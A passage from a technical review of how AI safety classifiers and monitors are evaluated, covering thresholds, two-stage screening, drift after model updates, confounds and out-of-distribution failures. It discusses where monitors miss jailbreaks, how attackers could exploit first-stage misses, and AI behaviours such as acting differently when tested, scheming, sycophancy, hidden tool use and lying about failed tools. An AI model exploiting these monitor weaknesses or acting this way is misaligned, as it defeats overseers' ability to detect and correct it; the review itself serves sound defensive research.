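Disagreements like this can occur only if the two ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the same is true of its precision–recall curve on that dataset. This is because, at a fixed TPR, the classifier with the lower FPR has the higher precision, whatever the prevalence.

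Partial AUROC can also emphasise the top of the ranking, as Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. Saito and Rehmsmeier had simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which was much better at low FPRs. Measuring the area only up to an FPR of 10% distinguished classifiers of this kind, and the result didn't depend on class balance. The area under the precision–recall curve did depend on class balance, even after Richardson and colleagues subtracted or divided by the random baseline, so it can't be compared across test sets with different balances.

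Prevalence can even change how classifiers rank by area under the precision-recall curve. In the oesophagus competition, the winning system had the largest area on the full test set, but another team had the largest median area at 100 healthy images per tumour image. Calculating the area by joining distant points on the curve with straight lines can greatly inflate it. Davis and Goadrich give a case where this produces 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

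McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing improvements by the area under the precision–recall curve can unfairly favour groups with more frequent positives. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% of one and 1% of the other were positive, this mainly benefited the first group. The results were more mixed on real datasets, where the groups' prevalences were closer. A developer who used this area to choose a classifier for several languages might similarly favour those with the highest share of unsafe traffic.

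They advise using AUROC when the harm from errors is unknown or misses are especially harmful, and the area under the precision–recall curve when false positives are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern. Safety classifiers don't fit neatly into either case, since their operators need few misses and few false positives. The critics are right that neither area is generally better. An operator choosing a threshold needs to know the precision at the expected prevalence and the TPR at a tolerable FPR.

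### When a second check makes low precision tolerable

Low precision is a serious problem if every flag blocks a user or needs human review. In the million-transcript example, reviewers who spent five minutes on each of the 10,094 flags would need about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each unsafe transcript found. If each flag only triggers a one-cent check by another model, checking them all costs about $100. The first classifier is then useful because it reduces a million transcripts to about 10,000 while keeping 95 of the 100 unsafe ones.

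Suppose the second check has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The two stages together have an FPR of 0.01%, which is 1% of 1%. The TPR also falls, to 85.5%, because either stage can miss an unsafe transcript.

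Independence is a strong assumption. The second stage receives only transcripts that the first has flagged, so the relevant FPR is its rate on the first stage's false alarms, which are unusual safe transcripts. Both models may flag a novelist's question about poisons, especially if they take the same text as input and were trained on similar data. The second stage could have an FPR of 1% on safe traffic as a whole and still flag most of the first stage's false alarms.

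| Share of first-stage false flags that the second stage repeats | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The second stage could have an overall FPR of about 1% in all four rows, because the 9,999 false flags are only 1% of the safe transcripts. The table keeps the number of true flags at 85.5 throughout. If the two stages tended to miss the same unsafe transcripts, the second would lose fewer of those the first had caught, which would raise the number of true flags to 90 at most.

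A second stage helps most when it has different information or makes different kinds of mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their two-stage systems sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Developers can measure the effect directly by testing the second stage on examples that the first has flagged. For example, according to Anthropic's figures for its auto mode, the second pass cleared about 95% of the first pass's false alarms and kept roughly 89% of its correct flags, though the 89% figure is based on few cases.

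Rarity also keeps the second stage cheap to run. Because almost all traffic is safe, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the average cost of a two-stage system as:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the first stage's FPR, the share of harmless examples it passes on to the second stage. An operator can therefore lower the first threshold to catch more unsafe material and let the second stage remove the extra false alarms. Raising the first stage's FPR from 1% to 5% would increase the second stage's workload fivefold, but the second stage would still examine only about one transcript in 20.

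When a weaker model screens prompts for a stronger one, any unsafe prompt the first model misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit this.

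## Choosing a threshold and whether it holds

Readers of a reported TPR and FPR need to know how the developer chose the threshold, because some methods make a classifier look better in a test than it will be in use. Even a carefully chosen threshold can stop working when users send different prompts, or when the developer updates the model whose activations a probe reads.

### Four ways to set a threshold

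The simplest method is to flag every example that scores 0.5 or more. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" does this implicitly, because it normally outputs the word with the higher logit. The resulting error rates vary widely between models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested language models as content moderators on 1,398 items from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

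Another method is to try every threshold on the test set and keep the one with the best result, such as the highest F1 or the largest TPR minus FPR. Medical researchers call that difference the Youden index, and its maximum is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

An operator with a limit on false alarms can use a quantile of the safe scores instead. The developer scores a set of safe examples and sets the threshold at a level that only 1% of them reach. With 1,000 safe examples, that is the tenth-highest score. Because these examples set the threshold, the developer should keep them separate from the test data. The method needs no unsafe examples, but this also means it doesn't control the TPR.

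The last method is to minimise the expected cost of errors. Writing π for prevalence, the cost per example is:

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the hypothetical classifier from the first section screens a million transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. The table gives the weighted total of errors at each threshold, with each false alarm counting as 1.

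| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 79,920 | 80,020 | 80,920 | 179,920 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 9,990 | 10,490 | 14,990 | 509,990 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 999 | 2,999 | 20,999 | 2,000,999 |

Each threshold has the lowest total penalty in one of the three cases. Which threshold has the lowest penalty also depends on prevalence. If only 1 transcript in 10,000 were unsafe and a miss carried a penalty of 100, it would be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

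Minimising cost is the most principled of the four methods, but it requires someone to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Gao describes both this method and a fixed limit on the false positive rate, but uses the limit and doesn't measure how bad either error is. A fixed limit still implies a judgement about how bad each error is, but leaves it unstated.

### Probability calibration is a different property

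A classifier's scores are calibrated as probabilities if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the examples scored 0.8 are unsafe. Researchers also call a threshold "calibrated" when it produces the intended FPR, and they often call the data used to set the threshold "calibration data". A classifier can have either kind of calibration without the other.

Probability calibration does make it easier to minimise cost. If an example has a probability p of being unsafe, letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. The operator should therefore flag it when p is at least:

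threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For calibrated scores, the default threshold of 0.5 is right when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is about 0.01.

Using scores as probabilities to choose a threshold works only if the scores match the prevalence in use. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a balanced test set, where it means odds of 9:1 that the example is unsafe. If only 1 example in 1,000 is unsafe in use, the same score means odds of 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%.

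Researchers usually measure probability calibration with expected calibration error. They group a classifier's verdicts into bands by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. In a 2024 preprint, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the best had an average calibration error of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses.

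A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 3 turns a score of 0.98 into 0.79 and a score of 0.02 into 0.21, but leaves 0.5 unchanged. Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no verdicts.

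Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a bad threshold or improve the ranking. An operator who uses it needs to convert the threshold along with the scores. In the example above, a threshold of 0.98 becomes 0.79, and an operator who left it at 0.98 would flag far fewer examples than before.

Good calibration doesn't imply good decisions either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, 12.7%, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in WildGuard, a guard model with an F1 of 92.8% on adversarial prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. A classifier that gives every example a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated but can't tell safe examples from unsafe ones.

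### Choosing the threshold on the test data

If a developer chooses the best threshold on a test set and reports error rates from the same set, those rates will tend to be too low. Any sample contains accidental patterns, and choosing the best performer favours thresholds that happen to fit them.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies of this depression questionnaire and treated them as a complete population. In this population, TPR minus FPR was largest at a threshold of 8 points, where the TPR was 80.4% and the FPR was 18.0%.

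The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, chose the best threshold in each sample, and compared its apparent TPR with the 80.4%.

| Participants in sample | Average overstatement of TPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 500 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 percentage points |

The chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21 points in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 points in samples of 1,000. When Levis and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 8 points in every sample, the average TPR was within a percentage point of the true value at every sample size. Small samples still gave noisy estimates, but the search for the best threshold caused the consistent overstatement.

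The average FPR at the chosen thresholds was never off by more than a percentage point. Only about a tenth of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases, and a few of them could change the TPR a lot. Many safety tests also have few unsafe examples. *AgentDecept*, for example, has 37 false-claim trajectories.

If a developer reads the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%, off the test set's own ROC curve, the safe test examples determine the threshold, so the FPR on those examples is 1% by construction. The same threshold would give a somewhat different FPR on new examples of the same kind. If the threshold came from 1,000 safe examples, the true FPR could easily be 0.5% or 1.7%.

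Like the *Telling FIBS* results, several figures in earlier sections come from thresholds chosen on the test data. Carlini and colleagues read their TPRs for privacy attacks from ROC curves. The strict-FPR results of Chegini and colleagues and of Na also appear to be points on the test sets' curves. The log-space AUROC of Cunningham and colleagues averages many such points. These figures are useful for comparing classifiers on the same data, but they don't predict how a threshold fixed in advance would perform. Gao and Kramár and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, using separate data.

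### Conformal risk control

A developer who has separate data for setting the threshold can choose one with a statistical guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called conformal risk control to do this. The monitor scores a language model's output repeatedly as the model writes it, and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold.

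To keep the FPR within a limit ε, the developer collects n safe outputs and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

n / (n + 1) × (FPR on the n outputs) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

This is the same as requiring (false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε. The 1 is added to both counts as if the next safe output had already caused a false alarm. With 1,000 safe outputs (n) and a limit of 1% (ε), the threshold may flag at most nine of them. No threshold can meet the same limit if there are fewer than 99 safe outputs.

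The guarantee requires that a new safe output come from the same population as the other 1,000. Its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The monitor raises a false alarm only if that score is among the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

That probability is an average over all the threshold-setting samples the developer might have drawn. The true FPR may be above the limit for any one sample, and in this example it would be for about 46% of samples if no scores were tied. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method that keeps the FPR within the limit for all but a chosen share of samples, such as 5%. This method requires a higher threshold, which in the version Gao uses could flag at most four of the 1,000 safe outputs instead of nine.

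Gao's rule also requires at least 59 independent safe examples to set a threshold for a 5% FPR limit. The chance that none of 59 random safe examples falls in the top 5% of the population is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so setting the threshold at their highest score gives at least 95% confidence that the FPR is within the limit. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent safe cases, so Gao set no threshold. There were therefore no alarms, but Gao didn't report this as an FPR of zero.

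Limiting the FPR guarantees nothing about the TPR, since even a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the limit. Schirmer and colleagues show this with a monitor for errors in a Mistral model's mathematical reasoning. With the FPR limit near 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of incorrect solutions when it used scores from a separate verification model, but only about half when it used the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words. Developers can use the same method to limit the miss rate instead, but then they have to accept whatever FPR results.

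The method also assumes that the threshold-setting data come from the same distribution as deployment traffic. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments the two matched, and conformal risk control kept the average FPR within its limit. When they differ, the FPR can exceed its target. In a study of agents facing prompt injection, Gao set thresholds to keep the FPR at or below 10%, but on the test tasks it was 18.7% for the activation probe and 20.0% for a monitor that combined the probe with text features. If the two sets of tasks had come from the same population, the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of such a high rate.

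Setting the threshold with more data of the wrong kind wouldn't solve this problem. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose continuously testing whether a deployed system has exceeded its promised error rate.

### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how thresholds transfer to real traffic. The study tested four classifiers that read a language model's internal activations or gradients. It ran each one on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against 12 families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse.

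The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the results for MTK, a classifier that compares a prompt's activations with those of known safe and malicious prompts. The TPR columns give the TPR after the researchers reset the thresholds using separate ToxicChat prompts.

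| Model | FPR with the curated 5% threshold | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, reset for 5% FPR | Mean TPR, reset for 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With the curated thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless real-user prompts instead of 5%. Real-user prompts tended to score higher than Dolly prompts, so more of them exceeded the threshold. Some of MTK's safe reference prompts came from Dolly, which would also lower its scores on Dolly prompts. Other classifiers had similar problems. On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of classifier and model flagged more than 5%, counting a baseline that detects only unusual text.

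The imprecision of a threshold set on 200 prompts doesn't explain the results. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, and most of the observed rates were higher. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 its average TPR across the attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The lost detections had depended on thresholds that also produced excess false alarms.

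The averages don't show some near-total failures. For one attack family on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but a TPR of 11.4%, at a measured FPR of 5.4%. If attack and benign scores were both bell-shaped with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a TPR of about 73% at the same FPR. The prompts in this family share a template, and most of their scores fell in a narrow band just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the FPR to 7.6% would have caught all of them. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for the same family was 0.918 and its TPR was 0.2%, but on Mistral it caught the whole family.

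Such gaps were common. Of the 16 combinations of internal classifier and model, 11 had a TPR below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts despite an AUROC of 0.85 or higher.

At an FPR of 1%, the best internal classifier was a simple linear probe on Llama-3, with an average TPR of 41.6% and an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on that model, 0.962, but less than half the probe's TPR at the same FPR.

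The choice of reference prompts also affected the results. MTK uses 1,600 of them, and when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew them at random for Mistral, MTK's TPR on one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% on the same test prompts. On Llama-3, replacing 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling a missed family raised the TPR for that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average TPR for the other families from 78.5% to 72.7%. A similar change on Mistral lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

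MTK's public release fixes a random seed for each model, and that seed determines the reference prompts. Out of about 50 seeds, the released seed gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but whatever the reason, a result from one favourable seed will be too optimistic, much like a result from a threshold tuned on test data.

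The study used public attacks that weren't tailored to these classifiers, so detection could be worse against a determined attacker. Some of the classifiers were adapted from their published versions. ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for an operator's own traffic, though thresholds transferred better between those two datasets than from Dolly to either.

### When the model behind a probe changes

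A threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same, because updating the model that a probe reads can change every score. Another November 2026 study, Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts. They then updated the model but left the probe and threshold unchanged.

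Shire and Kim ran 18 tests across 16 updates. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The other nine covered newer releases of instruction-tuned models and individual steps of post-training. The FPR at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

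The largest increase in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base model. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, though this was its largest change in any of the 18 tests. The TPR rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so someone who looked only at the TPR might have thought the update had improved the probe.

An update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral to the next had the opposite effect. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its previous value and the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. The probe ranked prompts almost as well as before, but at the old threshold it missed most of the harmful ones.

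AUROC stays nearly constant in these cases because the update moves safe and harmful scores together. If safe scores are normally distributed, the threshold that gives a 1% FPR lies 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking unchanged but increases the FPR at that threshold to about 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the new mean and standard deviation of the safe scores accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons.

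The threshold is easy to reset if the operator has kept the safe prompts used to set it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold at the same quantile. In the first nine tests, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02% without new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the TPR. In the test with the largest increase in FPR, the TPR was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will have the same problem as the Dolly thresholds.

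Stored safe prompts can also show whether the threshold needs to be reset after an update. Shire and Kim compared ways of detecting updates that had at least doubled or halved the FPR, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold before and after the update detected 94% of these changes and correctly ruled out 89% of the other cases. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, detected only 2% of the changes.

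Resetting a threshold helps only if the classifier still ranks examples well. In a March 2026 study, Sahoo and colleagues simulated updates by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance level, so no threshold would work.

The classifier in the simulation also remained confident. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 80%. When it reported 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. Expected calibration error grew from 1.2% to 22.6%. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

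But the simulated changes were probably much larger than they sound. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of magnitude 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. Their formula adds independent noise with that standard deviation to each coordinate of an embedding of length 1. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 30 degrees. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and barely change their order.

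Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers after every update, though they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. Shire and Kim's results suggest that resetting the threshold is often enough. To check that the classifier still detects unsafe material after a reset, an operator needs labelled unsafe examples as well as safe prompts, because safe prompts give the new FPR but not the new TPR.

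## Which safe and unsafe examples are compared

Developers testing a safety classifier must choose which unsafe examples to include and which safe ones to compare them with. This choice can move the AUROC of an unchanged classifier from nearly perfect to below chance. In the threshold tests above, harmless prompts from real users tended to score higher than curated harmless prompts, and such differences affect every separation metric.

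### Easy cases and hard ones

Suppose a classifier scores four kinds of request. Its average score is 0 for ordinary chats, 2 for safe questions on sensitive subjects, 3 for subtly harmful requests and 4 for obviously harmful ones. The scores within each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer could report any of these results.

| Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Cohen's d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
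|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant | Ordinary chats | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| Subtle | Ordinary chats | 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| Flagrant | Sensitive subjects | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Subtle | Sensitive subjects | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

Separation metrics look better when the comparison includes only obviously unsafe and obviously safe examples. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, because the evaluation covers only part of the range of cases that occur in practice. To avoid it, developers add hard negatives, which are safe examples that resemble unsafe ones.

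A test of only hard cases can also be misleading. At a threshold with a 1% FPR on ordinary chats, this classifier flags 37% of the safe questions on sensitive subjects. But if those questions make up 1% of safe traffic, the overall FPR is only about 1.4%. If developers report the FPR for each kind of safe example, operators can weight the rates to match their own traffic.

Medical research provides good evidence on the size of this bias. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people known to have a disease separately from people known to be healthy. In a cohort study, they test everyone from one population, such as all patients who arrive with a certain symptom. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) write in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that case-control studies tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls, which raises the TPR and lowers the FPR. They cite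 Lijmer and colleagues' 1999 review of 184 studies, which found that case-control designs overstated a test's performance about threefold.

Lijmer and colleagues measured performance by the odds ratio. A test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% has an odds ratio of 36. If the true odds ratio were a third of that, the TPR at the same FPR would be 57%.

The effect can be much larger for a single test. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of studies that used MRI scans to detect ruptured breast implants. Measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them. Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because an estimate from a narrow group can be correct for that group even though it shouldn't be applied to a wider one.

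Tests of safety classifiers often resemble case-control studies, with unsafe examples from one collection and safe examples from another. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results can depend on the safe collection. The study tested whether a language model's uncertainty about the next token could be used to detect harmful prompts. It estimated this uncertainty at a middle layer after each token and calculated how often it moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

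This signal had an average AUROC of 0.941 for both a Llama and a Qwen model when the safe prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chats, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues then switched to safe prompts from JailbreakBench, which cover sensitive subjects such as identity theft and hazardous waste. The average fell to about 0.35 for both models. For a Gemma model, it fell from 0.759 to 0.436.

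The AUROC of 0.35 means that the safe prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. For one set of harmful prompts, the Llama model's AUROC was only 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the safe and harmful prompts, but complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. They leave comparisons with simple features such as prompt length to future work, so a feature unrelated to harm could explain both the high figures and the low ones.

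### Matched requests on the same subject

A stricter test keeps the topic the same in both classes. For *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Schwarz had language models write pairs of requests with the same topic and similar framing, then reviewed every pair by hand. One request in each pair is for harmful help and the other is for help with legitimate work. For example, a request to analyse malware for an authorised investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt it for an attack.

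Schwarz trained a probe for each of five open models on easier data, which consisted of flagrantly harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz set thresholds to catch about 95% of the harmful AdvBench requests, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to new data. The table gives the range across the five models.

| | AdvBench requests and safe XSTest prompts | 70 matched pairs |
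|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| TPR | 94% to 98% | 94% to 100% |
| FPR | 0% to 1.2% | 69% to 99% |

The probe for Llama flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs. This problem didn't show up on the XSTest prompts, even though they are also hard negatives. A low FPR on one set of hard negatives therefore doesn't guarantee a low FPR on another.

The probes did detect some of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, scoring the harmful request higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But an operator needs one threshold for all subjects. Suppose a harmless and a harmful request about malware score 8 and 9, while a harmless and a harmful request about fraud score 4 and 5. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds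 using some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the FPR on the remaining pairs was 23% to 33%.

More flexible classifiers trained on the same easy data made the opposite error. They caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, though they flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

The training data explains much of this failure. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.98 or higher on pairs left out of training. But a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 after the same kind of training. The wording of the harmful and harmless requests therefore still differed in predictable ways, so the high scores don't prove that the classifiers learned to recognise harm.

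### Differences unrelated to safety

A confound is a feature that differs between the classes but isn't what the classifier should detect. If the unsafe examples come from one dataset and the safe ones from another, the classes may differ in length, format and topic as well as in safety. A classifier can then separate them by learning to recognise the datasets.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Researchers have trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts and treated their success as evidence of this awareness. But the probes could also succeed by detecting the distinctive format of benchmark questions, such as four lettered answers.

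In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ordinary user prompts in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually worded test prompts. The table shows the share of prompts in each group that two probes on a Llama model classified as evaluations.

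| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casually worded test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training set contains only benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts. A probe trained on it looks almost perfect on those two groups but misclassifies nearly every example in the other two. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had already matched the lengths of the two training groups. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, which also suggests that the probe is detecting format.

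Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned to recognise evaluations. However, all the user prompts in that experiment, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection, ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did. The probe may have learned to recognise the source instead. Testing it on user prompts and benchmarks from new sources would help show which it learned.

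A classifier can sometimes separate the examples using a shortcut that doesn't depend on the text at all. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect replies that sound supportive but reinforce a harmful belief. In one example, a user says they are useless, and the assistant gently agrees that they are limited and should stop trying. The team built a benchmark of 3,000 dialogue excerpts labelled harmful, neutral or productive, and measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

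The team's best system scored 0.935, but a classifier given only records of how each excerpt was made, such as its source dataset and the template behind it, scored 0.9946. Most real classifiers don't get such records, but the wording of the dialogues revealed much of the same information. A simple classifier based on single words and word pairs scored above 0.92, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a system understands the harm.

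Han and colleagues then built a cleaner benchmark, which paired each of 500 user contexts with a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply. The three kinds of reply had the same average length and number of sentences. The task was now to separate harmful replies from the other two kinds, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 on the matched benchmark |
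|---|---|
| Language model given a scoring guide | 0.345 |
| Construction records only | 0.400 |
| Punctuation, length and similar features | 0.483 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.503 |
| Text embeddings | 0.601 |
| Han and colleagues' system | 0.649 |

A third of these replies are harmful, so a classifier that calls every reply harmless also has a macro-F1 of 0.400. The construction records were therefore no longer useful. The team's system still did better than the alternatives, but it beat text embeddings by only 0.05 on a test set of 306 replies.

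### Finding and removing shortcuts

Matched examples remove only the confounds that the developer thought to match, such as topic or length. To look for remaining shortcuts, the developer can train a surface-only baseline, a simple classifier that uses features such as length, punctuation or word counts, and compare its result with that of the safety classifier. In Schwarz's study, two classifiers based only on words or strings of characters had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the easy data, so the probes' 0.996 or more was less impressive than it seemed. On the matched pairs, the same two classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567. When a baseline scores well, the safety classifier may be using the same shortcut, though the baseline's score doesn't prove that it is.

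Training a classifier on some datasets and testing it on another left out entirely helps check whether it works beyond its training sources. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, cite earlier work in which testing on the same source as the training data overstated the AUROC of safety detectors by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Splitting the data by source doesn't help if the same shortcut works in every source. Han and colleagues found that many excerpts in their original test set came from the same dialogues as excerpts in the training set. When they put all the excerpts from each dialogue in the same set, the macro-F1 of one version of their system fell only from 0.798 to 0.793. The telltale wording was common throughout the benchmark, so it remained in both sets even after they no longer shared dialogues.

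### Kinds of failure missing from the training data

A classifier in use will also meet kinds of unsafe behaviour that its developers did not anticipate. How well it handles them is hard to measure with commercial guard models, because these have already been trained on so many kinds of safety data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset. They then used their benchmark, MOOD, to test these models on seven kinds of failure that the training data excludes.

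Feng and colleagues also added novelty detectors, which give unfamiliar conversations a higher score whether or not they are harmful. One detector measured how improbable the text was according to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measured how far a conversation's activations lay from those of the safe training conversations, adjusted for how much activations normally vary. The team added a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score, making the weight as large as they could without reducing the TPR on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

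The table shows the true positive rates of guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, at thresholds that allowed a 1% false positive rate on safe conversations like those in the training data.

| Kind of unsafe conversation | Guard model alone | With both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Replies that try to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
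| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the eight rows | 38.8% | 45.7% |

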